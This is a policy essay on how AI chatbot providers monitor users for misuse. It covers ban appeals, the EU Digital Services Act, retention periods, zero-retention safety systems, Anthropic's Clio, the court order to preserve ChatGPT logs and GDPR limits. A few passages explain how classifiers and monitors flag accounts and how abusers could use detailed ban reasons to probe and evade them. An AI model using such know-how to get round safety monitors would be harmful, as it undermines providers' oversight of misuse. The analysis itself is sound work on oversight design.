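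A block notice that mentions only "policy violations" gives an innocent user nothing specific to contest. If the provider names the rule and the conversation, a security researcher can show that a client had authorised the test. If the provider cites a login from an unsupported country, the user can explain where they were.

**Human review.** Someone other than the original reviewer should read the appeal along with the relevant records. The provider could use a model to sort appeals, but a model that helped make the original mistake may well repeat it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* that Meta has given AI a larger role in both bans and appeals on Facebook and Instagram, and that the company says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff. Even if that is true, the users who appeal are disproportionately those the tools wrongly banned.

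OpenAI said in its report on 2024 that a person reviews appeals from users whose accounts it has closed. The subscriber with the supposed second account received a rejection in about an hour. An hour is long enough for someone to read a short record, but it leaves little time to investigate whether two accounts belong to the same person.

A large provider could afford human review. At ten minutes each, reviewing Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours, or roughly 70 full-time staff working for six months. Difficult cases would take longer, but many appeals from fake accounts would take less time.

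After a successful appeal, the provider should restore the user's stored conversations, custom tools and paid subscription, and refund the lost time. It should also correct the record that led to the ban. Constantin describes an influencer whose account Meta restored, banned again days later and restored once more. If the provider had warned other companies about the user, it should tell them about its mistake.

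An appeal takes time even when the process works well. While the user waits, the provider could usually let them read and download old conversations without running the model, as Anthropic already does for some banned users. This would do little to help a scammer, and it could let a wrongly blocked student keep their research notes.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on how online services remove content and restrict users, sets different duties for different types of service. Under Article 17, a company that hosts users' content must give a specific explanation when it removes content or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The explanation must include the facts behind the decision, how to challenge it, and whether the company used automation.

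Article 20 adds a free internal appeal, but only for online platforms, which make users' content available to the public. Users have at least six months to complain, and the company can't leave the decision entirely to software. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose decisions don't bind the company. The distinction between types of service can affect one company's products differently. Automattic owns both WordPress.com and Tumblr, and its *Transparency Report Update* (2024) describes them as having different duties, with mandatory appeals at Tumblr.

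Chatbots fit these categories badly because most conversations are private. A public catalogue of custom GPTs is much more like an online platform than a private chat is. OpenAI says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Anthropic says in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act. Someone banned for what they typed in a private chat therefore can't be sure of a legal right to appeal. A ban for using Claude in an unsupported country may also fall outside these articles, because it doesn't depend on the content.

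On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service in the Digital Services Act's strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The new duties start in January 2027. They include risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for researchers, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). The duties don't include a new right to appeal a ban, and how far they will apply to ordinary chat is unsettled. But researchers may be able to use this data to study wrongful bans if they can show that such bans contribute to a systemic risk.

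A legal right to appeal doesn't guarantee that companies handle appeals well. KPMG compared audits for 2024/2025 and found that content moderation duties, especially internal complaint handling, received the most negative opinions. Companies can also suspend people who repeatedly file unfounded complaints. According to Maynard, the largest services did this about 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, mostly at YouTube. These suspensions help companies deal with spam, but a wrongly banned user who keeps appealing could look much like someone abusing the system.

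### Whether detailed reasons help abusers

Providers have a serious argument for keeping explanations short. If a provider tells a scammer that it recognised their payment card, the scammer will use a different card next time. Attackers can already probe a visible safeguard, and naming the sentence that triggered a classifier would make that easier. Abusers may also appeal just to collect this information, and they can compare explanations across many accounts.

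The argument for withholding information is strongest for the signals that link accounts, but it doesn't justify withholding the rule that a user supposedly broke or the conversation involved. Those details help an innocent user, who may have no idea which of several hundred conversations caused the ban, much more than a scammer, who already knows that they asked for scam messages.

Blocks based on links between accounts are harder to handle. Telling the ChatGPT subscriber that their account was connected to another didn't help them disprove the connection, but naming the shared device or network might have helped a real offender hide it. The provider could keep the signal secret and ask the user questions, such as whether they share a computer or have bought a used one. An independent reviewer could see the full evidence in confidence.

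The Digital Services Act makes a similar compromise. It doesn't require a company to explain the removal of deceptive, high-volume commercial content, a category that includes much ordinary spam. A provider could give thousands of identical fake accounts only a brief notice and save detailed explanations for accounts with a real history of use. Some abusers would learn from those explanations, but a user who has paid for an account and relied on it for years should at least be told what they are accused of.

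## What monitoring costs in privacy

An activation probe can score a message as the model processes it, without anyone needing to see or keep the text. Reviewing an appeal is much more intrusive, because the reviewer has to read conversations that the user may have thought were private. Monitoring intrudes far more than that if a provider stores messages for years and a court then orders it to hand them over.

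### Scoring, storing, reading and disclosing

| Intrusion | What it allows a provider to do | What the user risks |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scoring | Stop an answer while the model is writing it | A wrongly blocked answer |
| Storage | Find a pattern across weeks or accounts | Theft, court orders and new uses of the data |
| Reading by staff | Check whether a flag is right | A stranger learning about their private life |
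| Disclosure | Warn the police or another company | Consequences the provider can't reverse |

A live classifier needs only automated scoring. Finding a pattern over several weeks requires stored records, but these don't always have to include the conversations. The provider can count an account's flags using only the account number, dates and scores, and can link accounts by comparing payment cards and devices. Separate watermark keys create another kind of record, carried in the user's text.

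Reviewers need the text once they have to decide what the flags mean, for example whether a security professional or a criminal triggered them.

A monitor's false positive rate affects users' privacy as well as their access. If staff read every flagged conversation, they will read 100 times as many innocent conversations at a 5% false positive rate as at a 0.05% rate.

### What the main providers keep

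| Service | How long the provider may keep conversations |
|---|---|
| Claude, consumers | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days. Up to 5 years if the user allows training. |
| Claude, business teams | Until someone deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Claude API | 30 days under the standard setting |
| ChatGPT, consumers | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in logs for abuse monitoring |
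| Gemini app, consumers | Saved by default, or 72 hours if the user turns saving off |
| Gemini app, businesses | As long as the administrator chooses, or 72 hours with history off |
| Gemini API | 55 days |

A flag can extend these periods considerably. If Anthropic's systems flag a consumer's chat as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Anthropic applies the same periods to business customers. A score can therefore outlast the conversation that produced it by up to five years, during which nobody could check whether the flag was right.

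OpenAI may keep a developer's logs for longer than 30 days, with no fixed limit, if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

Staff may also read conversations that no safety monitor has flagged, for reasons unrelated to misuse. Google sends some consumer Gemini chats to human reviewers to improve its products. Google (2025) says it separates these chats from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes their own copy. Terms.Law (2026), an automated summary of companies' terms, listed the same rules in June 2026.

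Access for misuse reviews is usually narrower. For its most capable models, Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers open stored business conversations, for example after an automated flag, and it logs every access in a record the reviewers can't alter. Microsoft requires a manager's approval before an employee can open a customer's content. For Azure OpenAI services based in the European Economic Area, the reviewers also work there.

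### Agreements to keep nothing

A bank or law firm may have promised its clients that no outsider will hold their information. Providers offer some of these customers "zero data retention", meaning they don't store prompts or answers once the model has replied. Consumers can't get these agreements. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's zero data retention never applied to its consumer plans.

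Zero-retention agreements have exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers and, according to its *API and data retention*, may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. If its monitor wrongly flagged 0.05% of requests, a customer who sent a million harmless requests a month could have about 500 of them stored. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review.

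Under such an agreement, a provider can still stop a harmful answer and count an account's flags, but it can't go back to earlier unflagged requests when a new one makes them look suspicious. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* names espionage and data extortion as misuse that may become visible only across many requests. Stolen credentials are also hard to detect without a record of how the rightful owner normally uses the account. For the same reason, reviewers could not see some of the banned biology platform's later conversations.

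Anthropic first tried to close the gap by withdrawing zero retention for its strongest models. From 9 June 2026, business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let Anthropic store their data for 30 days. Many found this difficult, especially in regulated industries. In September Anthropic announced a replacement, and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until it was ready. The announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, still says that effective detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time", so Anthropic evidently decided that it could accept weaker monitoring of these customers for a while.

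### Storing the data with the customer

Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, reached public beta in November. The customer stores its prompts and Claude's responses in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems search a moving window of this data for patterns of serious misuse. When they find one, they create a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses for the customer's security team (Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the conversations.

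OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. It began the rollout on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the customer, who can then choose to share conversations in an appeal.

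These systems eliminate most reading by the provider's staff, but The Stack points out that Anthropic's customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can examine. A customer that once had no record of its conversations now has one that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key or a dishonest employee, but badly when the customer is misusing the model. If the surveillance vendor that profiled social media users in the Persian Gulf had used such a system, the vendor itself would have received the alerts. Both companies reduce this risk by offering their systems only to eligible customers.

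OpenAI's signal helps here because it reaches someone outside the customer's organisation. But it gives only a category and a severity, which are weak evidence for a ban. Suppose 16% of the alerts are right and OpenAI can't read any of the conversations. An honest customer can show that an alert was wrong by sharing the relevant conversations, but a law firm may be unable to do that without breaking a promise to its client. OpenAI then has to either act on weak evidence or take no action.

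For severe risks, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers, and to let staff read what its classifiers flag. It promises to notify affected customers in writing beforehand. Advance notice is fair to innocent customers, but a company that is misusing the models could behave until the investigation ends or move to another provider.

### How Clio works

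Providers also want to know how people misuse their models in general, and they can learn a good deal about this without having staff read individual conversations. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system for the purpose called Clio. Suppose a nurse gives Claude her name and her hospital's and asks for help disputing an unpaid shift. Clio would handle the conversation in five steps:

- **Summarise.** A model describes the conversation in a sentence or two, with instructions to leave out identifying details. The nurse's becomes something like "the user wants help with a complaint about unpaid wages".
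- **Group.** Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts summaries with similar numbers together.
- **Describe.** A model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
- **Discard small groups.** Clio removes any group with too few conversations or separate users, since a description of three people's chats might identify one of them.
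- **Check and arrange.** A model looks for private details that remain in the descriptions. Clio arranges the surviving groups under broader headings, and analysts browse those.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages, Clio recovered the known mix of topics with about 94% accuracy. The test doesn't show how well Clio detects rare misuse, and discarding small groups makes Clio worse at detecting it. One person planning a biological attack among a million users would never form a group large enough to appear.

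Clio is much better at finding misuse that many accounts repeat. It revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation clearly broke the rules. Anthropic also used it to look for mistakes by its classifiers, which had wrongly flagged some people discussing fights in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

### From a group to an account

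Suppose an analyst sees a group of 4,000 conversations from 300 accounts, titled "writing product descriptions packed with search keywords". The provider can't ban a group. Some of the accounts belong to shopkeepers describing their own products, and the title doesn't show which. Somebody has to recover the list of accounts, look at each one's activity and probably read some of the conversations. All 300 account holders, including the shopkeepers, then lose the privacy that the grouping gave them.

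Anthropic accepted this. The ordinary version of Clio protects privacy by hiding who is in each group, but the safety version is useful because a limited number of the company's safety staff could link groups back to accounts. Anthropic said it didn't use Clio's output for automatic enforcement.

Google researchers made the conflict clearer in 2025 with a system called Urania, which does much the same work as Clio but adds a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. In its general form, the guarantee is

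P(output from D) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′) + δ

where D and D′ are two sets of data that differ in one record, ε limits how much that record can affect the result, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, adding one person's conversation can make any particular report at most about 2.7 times as likely. A report that would look much the same without a certain conversation can't be good evidence about that conversation. The stronger the guarantee, the less use the report is for deciding whom to block.

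Anthropic later developed hierarchical summarisation for enforcement and described it in 2025. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries to look for harmful patterns, including in a single account's activity. Reviewers can therefore read less of the original text, but they always know whose text it is.

### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

Once a provider has stored conversations, it can't fully control who else uses them. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train their models. The newspaper wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its work, and some of that evidence might have been in conversations OpenAI was deleting.

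On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted and temporary chats that OpenAI had promised to remove within 30 days. It affected people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit that led to the order. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

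The order didn't affect API customers with zero retention agreements, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. It also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, so the loss of privacy fell mainly on the users least able to negotiate.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the two sides that the court approved in October. But the logs already saved under the order stayed available for the case, and OpenAI had to keep preserving data from accounts that the news publishers had identified.

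In November 2025 Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that the vast majority had nothing to do with the case and offered to search for relevant ones instead. Stein upheld this order too in January 2026, citing the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the data. These protections help, but people often describe their jobs, families and illnesses in chats, and those details may still identify them after software removes their names.

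OpenAI had stored these conversations for purposes other than copyright lawsuits. Police and governments can also ask for stored conversations, and Anthropic publishes reports on the requests it receives. A provider can promise not to misuse the conversations it keeps, but it can protect users from demands it can't lawfully refuse only by deleting those conversations.

### Whether people write less freely

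Monitoring may also harm people whose conversations nobody reads, if they avoid certain subjects because they think someone could be reading. The best-known measurements of this effect come from other technologies, and none of them shows how monitoring by a provider affects what people type to a chatbot.

Jonathon Penney (2016) compared views of Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance. He chose 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects that readers might fear would attract attention. Views of these articles fell by roughly a fifth or more, and the drop appeared to last. Looking up "car bomb" on Wikipedia is legal, and most people who do it are presumably curious about the news. However, the study had no randomly chosen control group, so other changes in readers' interests could explain part of the fall.

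In an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016), 255 people saw an invented Facebook post about US air strikes. Some first read a reminder that the government might monitor what they did online. Among those who thought surveillance was justified, the reminder made people less willing to express an opinion they believed was unpopular. Random assignment strengthens the evidence that the reminder caused this effect, but participants only reported what they would be willing to do.

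Both studies are about government surveillance, which people may fear more than a company's safety checks. But people tell chatbots things they would not post on Facebook, so they may have more to hold back. The Reddit user who avoided an AI tool for fear of a warning is only one case.

A provider could fairly easily measure how awareness of monitoring affects what users ask about. It could show a prominent, truthful notice about monitoring to a random half of its new users and compare how often each half asks about health, sex or politics. Software could score the conversations without anyone reading them.

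### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a provider to monitor for misuse if it has a legal basis. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", under Article 6, which has three conditions. The provider must have a genuine purpose, such as preventing fraud. The monitoring must be necessary for that purpose, so the provider can't store conversations if scoring them without storing them would work equally well. And the users' interests must not outweigh the provider's.

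Companies can most easily show that monitoring is necessary when they use a live classifier, and have the most difficulty when they store data for a long time. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, so Google and OpenAI chose their own retention periods of 55 and 30 days, and each has to justify its choice. Anthropic's seven-year retention of safety scores looks hard to defend, because Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and lets companies keep it in identifiable form only as long as necessary. Once the flagged chat is gone, nobody can test whether its score is accurate.

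Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing data about a person's health, religion, politics or sexuality unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests isn't one. A monitor that reads every message will process a great deal of this data. Providers may be able to rely on explicit consent or on a law that serves a substantial public interest, but neither fits routine monitoring well. Consent, for example, isn't very freely given when users must agree before they can use the service.

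The provider must also tell users what it collects, why and for how long. Users can ask for a copy of their data, which should normally include flags on their account, but the provider can withhold details if disclosing them would harm other people's rights. Users can object to monitoring that relies on legitimate interests, but the provider may continue if it has compelling grounds. Before starting monitoring that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the provider must assess the risks in writing.

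Article 22 restricts decisions made entirely by software if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing a chatbot account that someone needs for work could be serious enough to qualify, though losing a free account may not be. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had dismissed several drivers by essentially automated means, because it could show little more than symbolic human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that year that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A provider would therefore have a weak defence if its reviewer always accepted the monitor's score.

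Human review protects users from unfair bans, but it also requires someone to read their conversations. The least intrusive approach is to let software handle mild, reversible actions and have a person read only what is needed before a ban. Article 22 of the GDPR won't help a company that loses its account, because the regulation protects people, not businesses.

The law also distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which acts on a controller's instructions. In its data agreement with business customers, OpenAI (2024) described itself as a processor and listed safety monitoring as one of the services it provides to them. The processor role is plausible when monitoring protects the customer from someone using a stolen key, but less plausible when OpenAI uses the results to enforce its own rules against the customer, because the GDPR treats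 a processor that decides its own purposes as a controller. OpenAI would then need its own legal basis for reading what the customer's employees wrote, and would have to explain the monitoring to those employees directly.
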